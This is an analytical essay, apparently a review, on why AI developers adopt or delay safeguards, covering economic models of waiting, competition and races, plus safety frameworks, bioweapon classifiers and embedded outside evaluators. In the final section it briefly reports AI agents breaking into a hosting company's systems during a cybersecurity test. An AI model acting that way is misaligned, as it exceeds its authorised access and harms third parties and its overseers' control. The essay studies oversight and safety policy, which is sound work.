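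In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use the space shuttle Challenger to warn against waiting for harm to appear. Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A record without accidents can mislead a company that has no safeguard just as easily as one that has a safeguard. They also cite research which found that many tests meant to measure whether an AI system is harmless mostly measured how capable it was. A developer relying on such a test could credit a safeguard with an improvement that came from a better model.

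Adopting a measure early also risks lock-in. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points to nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped later reactors at the expense of safer and more efficient designs. Gans worries that the same could happen with AI designs, and suggests funding alternatives while one design dominates the market. Safeguards could also become locked in if customers, auditors and regulators all came to expect the first filter that was good enough to sell.

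An unproven measure can also take money from a better one. Gordon and colleagues show that if a firm's security budget is fixed and already well spent, any government incentive that shifts money between uses will lower its security. If the money was badly spent, the shift could help or hurt, and if the budget can grow, the incentive can raise security. Similarly, if an AI company's safety staff are fully occupied, spending three months on a fashionable filter leaves them three months less for testing the model. This is a good objection to a particular measure when the company can name a better use of the time, but a weak one when it would put the savings into something unrelated to safety.

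There seem to be no published estimates of how often AI safeguards have caused any of these harms. The harms are reasons to adopt a new measure carefully, and a company can mostly guard against them by keeping its other precautions and making the new measure easy to remove.

### Whether the evidence comes from time or from use

The case for waiting depends on evidence arriving even if the company does nothing. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) make this assumption about technologies such as AI. In their model, society learns about a new technology's dangers as time passes, however few people use it. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, but if one does happen, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it.

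The best policy in the model is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. In one example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will lead to disaster, after 20 years on average, and half the industries using it could not switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. The technology that adds more growth should spread more slowly because it could also do more damage, while a short delay gives up little of the technology's long-run benefits.

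Gans replaces learning by waiting with learning by doing, in which harm can come to light only if people use the technology. Let $b$ be the benefit in each of two periods, $d$ the damage if the technology is harmful, and $\mu$ the probability that it is. If adoption is reversible, adopting fully and continuing only if no harm appears is worth

$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b$$

With $b = 1$, $d = 2$ and $\delta = 0.9$, this is positive when $\mu$ is below about 66%. Without the chance to learn, the limit would be 50%, so a planner who expects to lose in the first period may still adopt to learn. If adoption cannot be reversed, an optimistic planner should slow down, while a pessimistic one may still want to start on a small scale. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption could help people learn in practice, but note that it could also raise the risk.

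Learning from the passage of time and learning from use can also depend on each other. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two and allow for side effects that become visible only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough. A week of heavy use or a year of light use might miss these effects. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator who does not know how an AI firm learns can get the best worst-case result by capping how fast the firm scales up and adjusting the cap as news comes in.

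All three papers are about how fast AI itself should spread, so the waiting they discuss means holding back the source of the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for caution supports a company that keeps a model off the market until its filter has been tested. If the company instead releases the model and delays the filter, the irreversible mistake is more likely to be the harm done by an unprotected model, so the same argument favors adopting the filter early.

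Gans's reasoning applies more directly to filters. Many are easy to switch off, and laboratory tests give only limited evidence of how well they work. Gans expects laboratory learning to work best when laboratory conditions match those outside, and to struggle where AI interacts with human behaviour. Attackers who change their methods are a clear example of such behaviour. If a filter can be judged only in real use, that is a reason to try it early, at least for harms that occur often enough to observe.

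Waiting can also become more harmful over time if the model is spreading or becoming more capable. In the filter example, payoffs lost a tenth of their value in one period, and waiting was worthwhile if $e$ was above 15%. If they lose a fifth, $e$ has to be above 33%, and if they lose 30%, it has to be above 57%. If they lose more than about 43%, even certain evidence is not worth waiting for. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower scaling gives more time to develop countermeasures, and that harm may be harder to reduce once a technology is in wide use. These are again reasons to delay the model, and they don't support leaving a finished safeguard unused.

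### When the demand for proof never ends

Casper and colleagues argue that a demand for evidence can become a reason never to regulate. They were responding to calls for "evidence-based AI policy", including a 2024 article in which Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policies which commit a government heavily should rest on strong evidence of risk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had similarly said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

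Casper and colleagues compare such calls with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation by asking for more research. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the company's campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." They also object that five of the article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not list, although a general note about unlisted affiliations was added later. These ties are a reason to read the article critically, but they don't show that its argument is wrong. The two sides are closer than they seem, since Bommasani and colleagues themselves called for incident reporting and monitoring.

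In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers go about it, for example by requiring them to assess risks, report incidents or register large models. Casper and colleagues concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing evidence and usually require little more than paperwork.

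The distinction also applies to measures that companies adopt voluntarily. A developer may reasonably want better evidence before it makes its model refuse all questions about a branch of biology, since that would turn away students and doctors. But this doesn't excuse failing to record how often its existing filter blocks a request or how often users complain, because without those records it won't have better evidence next year either.

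In the filter example, $e$ was given, but in reality it depends partly on what companies measure and publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what went wrong. Casper and colleagues add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. If every developer follows this advice, $e$ stays close to zero, and waiting for evidence amounts to not adopting safety measures.

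One way to tell whether a company is really waiting for evidence is to ask what would end the wait. Tewari recommends that a company starting a pilot name in advance the results that would lead it to deploy or to give up, since otherwise the pilot can go on indefinitely. A developer holding off on a bioweapon filter could likewise say what blocking rate in adversarial tests, and what rate of wrongful refusals, would persuade it to install one, who is running those tests, and when it will decide if no results arrive.

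## The view that cost and competition hold adoption back

On the third view, many companies would hold back even after good evidence showed that a safety measure works, because the measure costs money, makes their product slightly worse, or drives customers to a rival that goes without it. Cost and competition could therefore explain a delay that continues after doubt about the measure has gone, whereas free-riding and the case for waiting both depend on that doubt.

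Cost alone can stop a company from adopting a safety measure. If a filter costs 3 and is certain to prevent harm worth 10, but 8 of that harm would have fallen on people outside the company, the company would pay 3 to gain 2. It would never install the filter, whether or not it had rivals. Competition matters for other measures, those that would pay for themselves if every company adopted them.

### The filter game with a loss to the rival

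Adding one term to the two-firm filter game shows this. The filter still costs 3 and has an even chance of being worth 10, but a firm that adopts in the first period while its rival waits now loses $k$ to that rival, perhaps because some customers dislike the refusals and switch.

| A firm's own payoff | Rival adopts now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 2 | 2 − k |
| Wait | 3.15 + k | 1.8 |

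If the rival adopts, waiting was already the better choice, and $k$ makes it better still. If the rival waits, adopting is better only while $2 - k$ is more than 1.8, so once $k$ exceeds 0.2, waiting is best whatever the rival does. Both firms then wait and get 1.8 each, although they would get 2 each by adopting together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Amodei fears over bioweapon classifiers.

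A loss of 0.2 is only a fifteenth of the filter's price, and even smaller losses matter. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm adopts at once with probability

$$q = \frac{0.2 - k}{1.35}$$

With $k$ at 0.1, that probability is about 7%, down from 15% when there was nothing to lose. The chance that neither firm starts rises from 73% to 86%.

Now suppose both firms know that the filter works. Adopting together is worth 7 each, and adopting together one period later is worth 6.3. There is nothing left to learn from a rival, but a firm still does best to wait if $k$ is above 0.7. With $p$, $V$, $C$ and $\delta$ as before, waiting is best whatever the rival does when

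$$k > (1-\delta)(pV - C)$$

The right side is what a firm loses by delaying the measure for one period. Proof therefore helps by raising the loss firms will accept from 0.2 to 0.7, but it doesn't remove the problem.

The delay lasts only one period here because a firm that adopts alone loses $k$ only in the first period. If it also lost $k$ in the second, firms would never adopt the uncertain filter once $k$ was above 2, the filter's expected gain. For the filter known to work, the limit is 7. Competition can therefore prevent adoption altogether, whereas free-riding in the original game could do so only if a trial had failed.

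The follower gains the $k$ that the first firm loses, so it could still afford to pay its rival to go first, but the payment would now also have to cover the rival's lost customers.

### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance lost to safety measures, including through extra computing and refusals of harmless requests. Only the part of this tax that loses business to rivals belongs in $k$. A developer that runs a classifier as a filter pays for the computing whatever its rivals do, so that expense is part of the filter's price. The developer loses business to a rival only if customers leave over higher prices, slower answers or refusals. A filter that refuses one query in 2,000 could be expensive to run and still drive away almost no customers. Text watermarking could be cheap to run but lose more business, because it lets other people detect that a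 customer used AI.

Without figures on lost customers, nobody outside the companies can say whether $k$ is above or below the threshold for any particular safety measure. Tsoy mentions ways to reduce the tax, such as mixing data that keeps a model useful into its safety training, but reports no measurement of the tax.

If computing cost were the main obstacle, the steep fall in the cost of running Claude's classifiers should have led more developers to adopt classifiers of their own, yet some still have none. This is only weak evidence that computing cost isn't the whole explanation, because even the lower cost may be too much for a company with thin margins, and a newcomer's first classifier may cost more than Anthropic's latest.

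### Releasing a product early

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives the fullest model of how competition and free-riding together affect the release of AI products. In the model, two firms can each release an AI system in the first period, in the second, or never. Each system may be unsafe, and an unsafe system causes a disaster in the period it is released. The firm then pays for part of the damage and withdraws the product. A safe system earns a profit in every period it is on sale.

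A firm that holds back can use the first period for testing. The test never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it catches an unsafe one only some of the time. The firm also sees whether its rival's release went well, which is evidence about its own system. The risks are correlated because many AI products build on a few similar models and may share their flaws. But holding back can reduce the firm's market share, since a rival that released early and safely keeps more than half of the market when the firm enters.

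Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this first-mover advantage. Early users supply data that improves the product, customers find switching troublesome, and a lab with a better model can use it to build the next one. They also cite work suggesting that the data advantage is weaker when rivals can get the same data or when additional data soon stops improving the product.

The following example uses their formulas. Each of the two systems has a 60% chance of being unsafe, and either both are safe or neither is. A firm that has the whole market earns 1 per period if its system is safe, and a disaster costs it 1. If both firms are on the market, they share profits and losses. The two periods count equally.

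| A firm's expected profit | First mover keeps 55%, test catches 75% | First mover keeps 90%, test catches 75% | First mover keeps 90%, test catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| It releases early, rival waits | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| It waits, rival releases early | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Both wait | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

When the first mover keeps only 55% of the market, each firm does better to wait, whatever the other does, because it would rather see how its rival's release turns out. So neither releases, and each earns 0.07 instead of the 0.10 it would earn if they released together. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

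Raising the first mover's share to 90% reverses the choice. Both firms now release immediately and earn 0.10 each, which is the best they can do jointly, so the race has ended the free-riding. But if the test also becomes more reliable, waiting together would be worth 0.14. The firms still release early because each fears losing the market, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

They still assume equal periods and a disaster that costs a firm one period's profit, but when they allow imperfect tests and partial correlation, they find three regimes that depend largely on how likely a system is to be unsafe. If the first mover keeps 75% of the market, premature release can occur when that chance is between 50% and 60%. From 60% to about 73%, too little entry can reduce the firms' profits. Above 73%, competition makes no difference because neither firm would release early even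 if the two coordinated. In the first two regimes, the distortion appears only for some combinations of test quality and correlation.

These boundaries assume the firms settle on the outcome they both prefer when there is more than one equilibrium. If they don't, premature release becomes much more common. A firm may rush only because it expects its rival to rush, even though both would rather wait. Choi and colleagues call this "fear of missing out". It arises when a firm learns more from its own test than it would from its rival's release, so it loses little information by moving at the same time.

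Too little entry reduces the firms' profits but does not necessarily harm the public. The public is best off when neither firm releases in the first period, if a disaster would do enough damage to society and the two periods count about equally.

Choi and colleagues leave firms' spending on safety out of their model and name it as a subject for later work. The first firm to release takes customers, so competition weakens the temptation to let the other firm run the experiment. Comparing their model with the filter game suggests that competition has the opposite effect when the experiment is a costly safety measure, because the first firm to adopt it loses customers.

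The filter game can represent both releases and safeguards, because a release is like a measure with a negative $k$, where the firm that goes first alone gains from its rival. If a firm gained more than 1.15 this way, both firms would adopt at once and neither would free-ride. If it lost more than 0.2 by going first alone, neither would start. An industry can therefore be quick to release models and slow to adopt safeguards even if its managers feel the same way about risk in both cases.

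This comparison is an inference from two simple models, and it depends on customers either disliking the measure or being indifferent to it but facing a higher price because of it. The two decisions can also affect each other. A developer rushing to release a model has less time to finish the filter, so a race to release models may delay safeguards even when the safeguards don't drive customers away.

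### When competing firms hold back

Firms in a race still have something to lose from a disaster, and several papers from 2026 model when that is enough to slow them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms compete, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and more likely the further ahead it gets. Each firm can race at top speed or "pace" itself, which means staying level with safety research.

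The result depends on $h$, a summary measure of how dangerous racing is. Let $g$ be the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, $\alpha$ the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and $\beta$ the rate at which it shrinks with the rival's. Then:

- if $h < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint from a level start is not;
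- if $h$ lies between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and restraint are both equilibria;
- if $h > (1-g)\alpha$, restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower limit exists because a firm that races forever is guaranteed at least what it would get if both firms raced, whatever its rival does. If that is more than it would get if both held back, no promise or threat will keep it from racing.

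In one of the paper's examples, $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1 and $g$ is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. With $h$ at 0.9, two evenly matched firms get 0.40 each if both pace and about 0.34 if both race. But against a rival that never slows down, a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down and 0.345 if it keeps racing. So two firms can be stuck in a race even though both would do better if both paced. Above the upper limit, a firm gains from a brief slowdown even against a rival that always races.

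Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms cannot see each other's unreleased models, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, firms can sustain restraint only if the lag between building a model and releasing it is short enough, but when the danger is high, they can sustain it regardless of the lag.

Firms in this model hold back because a disaster would end their own profits, and they do not consider harm to others. For safeguards, this suggests that a company might accept a competitive loss to adopt a filter against an attack that could bring down the whole industry, but would have no such reason to adopt a filter against fake intimate images.

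Gan estimates how much of the labs' hurry comes from competition for leadership and how much from each lab bearing only part of the danger it creates. In the same illustrative scenario of three racing labs, Gan calculates that one more month of delay would reduce cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and counting only a third of the danger would lead the labs to refuse an extra month only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.75 points, so the prize for arriving first must account for the rest of the hurry.

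If the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, removing the prize would close more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If it is 25%, removing the prize would close 69% of the gap. These shares are smaller if the prize is removed only after each lab is made to bear all the danger it creates. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case.

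In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that makes every lab slow down, because its rivals slow only part of the way. More safety work without a slower pace also has limited effect. If every racing lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety research instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if the rule slowed every lab.

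Another model, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, comes closer to the choice of whether to adopt a safeguard, because its firms divide their resources between speed and safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that as more firms enter the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, some firms keep trying to win even when they expect advanced AI to do more harm than good.

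But in the same model, a firm has some power to change the outcome. If it can convincingly commit itself to a slower and safer course, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Announcing a filter that the developer can switch off overnight is not much of a commitment. In the model, extra resources can also sometimes improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can then spend on both safety and speed. This fits the idea that cost is itself an obstacle.

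There is little direct evidence of such pressure inside AI companies. Choi and colleagues cite Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. He wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". In the passage they quote, he doesn't attribute the pressure to competitors or mention a safeguard that the company delayed.

### A race between human players

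Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

Players were paired, and each took the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round:

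| A player's payoff per round | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

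The data supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and their paper gives conflicting accounts of whether that group played Unsafe more or less often, so it is safer not to rely on that comparison.

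The game's structure may explain why the risk level mattered so little. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays Safe, one Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, the chance of a setback would be only 10%, so the expected prize would rise from 50 to 90, which could attract players who weren't reckless.

In an analysis that the researchers had not planned, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high in the round after an opponent had played Unsafe as in the round after an opponent had played Safe. Another analysis, planned for the question about risk appetite, points the same way but less clearly (p = 0.057). The study cannot establish that one move caused the next, because both depended on what had happened earlier in the race.

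The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). A simpler version shows a weak effect in the opposite direction, possibly because players who often choose Unsafe also tend to be ahead.

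The experiment modestly supports the view that competition delays safety measures. Ordinary people playing for small stakes gave up safety more readily when an opponent had just done so. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Players who took risks also endangered only themselves, whereas a company without a filter puts other people at risk too.

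### When competition raises safety spending

Tsoy models travel agencies that rent a chatbot from the same developer and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Competition leads the agencies in the model to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

Each agency loses money from its own chatbot's accidents, for instance through a damaged reputation or a fine. Safety training makes accidents rarer, which lowers the agency's costs and lets it win customers from other agencies. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry, because another agency has lost them. Agencies that coordinated would therefore buy less training than competing ones.

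The size of the effect depends on the number of firms $m$ and on how similar their services are, measured by $\gamma$ from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A cut in one firm's costs is worth more to that firm than to the industry by a factor of

$$\frac{2+\gamma(m-2)}{2-\gamma}$$

With five firms and $\gamma$ at 0.5, this is about 2.3. If accidents are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, so that doubling the data halves them, each firm buys about 53% more training than the industry would choose for it.

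Adding competitors does not always make products safer, because each firm then has less business and so less reason to cut accident costs. With the same values, going from two firms to five reduces the training each firm wants by about 17%. In a related model with one provider and one customer firm, even weak regulation can backfire, an effect Tsoy does not find.

Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes the chatbot less useful. The firm has already chosen its preferred balance between safety and usefulness, and extra data only helps it get closer to that balance. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, because a more accurate answer is both safer and more useful. It is less reasonable where a safeguard has to refuse or slow down requests that customers want answered.

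Assuming that the firm pays for its own accidents reverses the result. If outsiders bear the harm instead, safety training no longer lowers the firm's costs, and under Tsoy's formula the agencies do no training. A firm that bought training anyway would have an expense its rivals avoided. If it also had to raise its prices or refuse more requests, it would be back in the filter game with a positive $k$.

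Whether competition speeds up a safeguard or delays it can depend on who bears the harm. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad advice hears from the customer, who may book elsewhere next time, so the agency has reason to fix the chatbot before its rivals fix theirs. Most victims of a biological attack would not be customers of the developer whose model the attacker used, and they might never learn which model it was. Competition is therefore much more likely to delay a filter against that kind of harm, unless the developer expects a disaster to destroy its own business too.

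## The view that leading developers adopt early and others follow

Anthropic switched on its bioweapon filter in May 2025 despite competitive pressure. No law required the filter, and nobody had shown that it would stop a real attack. Cases like this support the fourth view, that a few leading developers adopt safety measures early and the rest of the industry follows.

### The argument for a race to the top

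In its announcement of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this process a "race to the top", in which "different industry players are incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards".

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was a set of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, the company would have to put stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic hoped that other developers would write similar policies, which might become voluntary standards or inform new laws.

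The policy was also meant to change Anthropic itself. Holden Karnofsky helped devise policies of this kind in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. He argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a public promise can work without being ironclad, because a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had set for itself.

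Karnofsky's example is the effort to stop people from tricking Claude into giving weapons advice. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints about wrongful refusals, judged requests for exemptions, and worked with partner companies so that their copies of Claude ran the same classifiers. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

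His account also contains a strong argument against waiting for proof. Anthropic activated the safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer that insisted on such evidence before adding a filter would still not have one. Anthropic adds that more powerful models are available by the time these long studies finish. In the one-firm filter example, waiting made sense only if useful evidence had at least a 15% chance of arriving by the next period. If every study finishes after a more powerful model is available, the real chance may be much lower.

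### What the first firm gains and the second saves

Adopting a safety measure first can bring benefits that offset the drawbacks. A reputation for safety may help a developer recruit researchers and win regulators' trust. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or dealings with regulators. Business customers may also care about a developer's safety, because they can inherit legal and operational risks from it. Once one developer runs a filter, a rival without one could look negligent after an attack, so fear of lawsuits may lead the rival to adopt one too.

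Nobody seems to have measured these rewards, but the two-firm filter game gives a sense of how large they would need to be. If a firm that adopts in the first period gets a reward $R$, whatever its rival does, free-riding ends once $R$ is above 1.15, the same threshold as for business won from a rival. Smaller rewards also help. With $R$ at 0.5, the probability that each firm adopts immediately in the mixed equilibrium rises from 15% to 52%, and the probability that neither does so falls from 73% to 23%.

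A follower may pay less than the leader because it can use published designs and avoid the leader's mistakes, which makes following easier and leading less attractive. If the filter costs a follower 1.5 instead of 3, waiting while the rival adopts is worth about 3.83, and the reward needed to rule out free-riding rises from 1.15 to about 1.83. The saving is limited in practice because a company can copy a classifier's design from a paper but still has to get its own departments to work together.

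In a race to the top, one firm's adoption makes its rival more willing to adopt. Suppose a firm that adopts alone loses 0.5 in business to its rival, as it might in the version of the game with competition. But the rival now suffers reputational damage worth 2 because it lacks a filter that the other firm has.

| A firm's own payoff | Rival adopts now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 2 | 1.5 |
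| Wait | 1.65 | 1.8 |

Each firm now does best to copy the other, so both adopting and both waiting are equilibria. If one firm publicly makes a binding commitment to adopt, its rival gains by adopting too, and the leader gets 2 instead of 1.8. Anthropic's argument depends on something like this. If the damage to the rival's reputation were less than 1.65, the rival would keep waiting, and the leader would get only 1.5.

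### Safety frameworks from 2023 on

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework for severe AI risks. When it did so in September 2023, there was hardly any evidence that such a document would reduce harm. Language models were still mostly chat programs, and the policy dealt with dangers that Anthropic expected later.

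According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that had followed by early 2026. The first followers acted too soon to have learned whether Anthropic's policy prevented any harm.

The companies that followed Anthropic were also influenced by METR, which had been promoting safety frameworks, and by a 2024 summit in Seoul, where a group of developers promised to publish them. Stelling and colleagues found that twelve companies, including Anthropic, had kept this promise and six, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. It is therefore hard to say how many companies would have followed Anthropic without the summit.

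A published framework is also much less than a working safeguard. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The last column of the table combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of 12 companies | Best practices combined |
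|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 41% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% | 54% |

If companies had copied the best of one another's frameworks, the overall median score would be close to the one in the last column, but it is only a third as high. The basic if-then structure did spread. Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% for having a procedure to decide whether a model may go ahead. But eight score zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk, a role that Anthropic describes in some detail. This role may have spread less because such an executive can get in the way of a launch.

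These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it writes. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

### Safeguards switched on as a precaution

Running a classifier costs more than publishing a policy, so whether other developers adopt classifiers is a stronger test of this view. In May 2025, Anthropic activated protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which included classifiers that check users' requests and the model's responses. These protections were meant mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had tested the classifiers in the laboratory but had no proof that its models were dangerous enough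 to need them.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated its new ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. The two companies were probably preparing in parallel, because OpenAI already had its own framework and two months was too short to learn much from Anthropic's experience.

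Other developers have been slower. In February 2026, nine months after its own step, Anthropic reported only that "some companies" had built similar classifiers.

Anthropic describes the costs of ASL-3 as reasonable but warns that the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for a single company to put in place. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If so, a race to the top may work only for measures that one company can put in place alone.

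A company that leads on one risk may not lead on another. Anthropic's earlier policy listed cyberattacks only as a capability under assessment, and Williams and Freund note that the 2026 version no longer mentions them. Many other developers' frameworks cover cyberattacks.

Early adopters can also set a poor example. Karnofsky worries that ASL-3 led Anthropic to focus on preventing theft of its models and neglect more routine security work. A rival that copied the policy closely could make the same mistake.

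### Outside evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its account of the evaluation.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an evaluator, wanted outsiders to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It had an interest in the outcome because it was preparing to do such work.

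In September, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators this kind of access at Anthropic, including offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, dates Altman's pledge to 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared.

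There was little evidence at that point that embedded evaluators would make AI safer. The closest thing to a trial was the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for which two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

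Both companies have since begun to carry out their pledges. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. OpenAI first published principles for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that these included time for the company to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, 65 days after the pledge, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

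Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms differ considerably. The details below about Anthropic's arrangement come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Those about OpenAI's come from Mowshowitz, Mother Jones, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
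|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves staff in advance; assessors must involve the company before a substantive talk with anyone else |
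| Publication | Anthropic cannot block it, but may ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data | OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Information from staff | Covered by the same publication terms | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence to publish it |

METR's work at OpenAI is also narrower than its work at Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that the work will begin with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that OpenAI concedes the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for success. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations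 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI started the pilot without being forced to, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI did not mention the pledge and presented the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies agreed to independent evaluation. In the same week, California sued OpenAI over what the state called a loss of control of the company's systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may therefore have been responding to governments and to its own incidents as much as to Anthropic.

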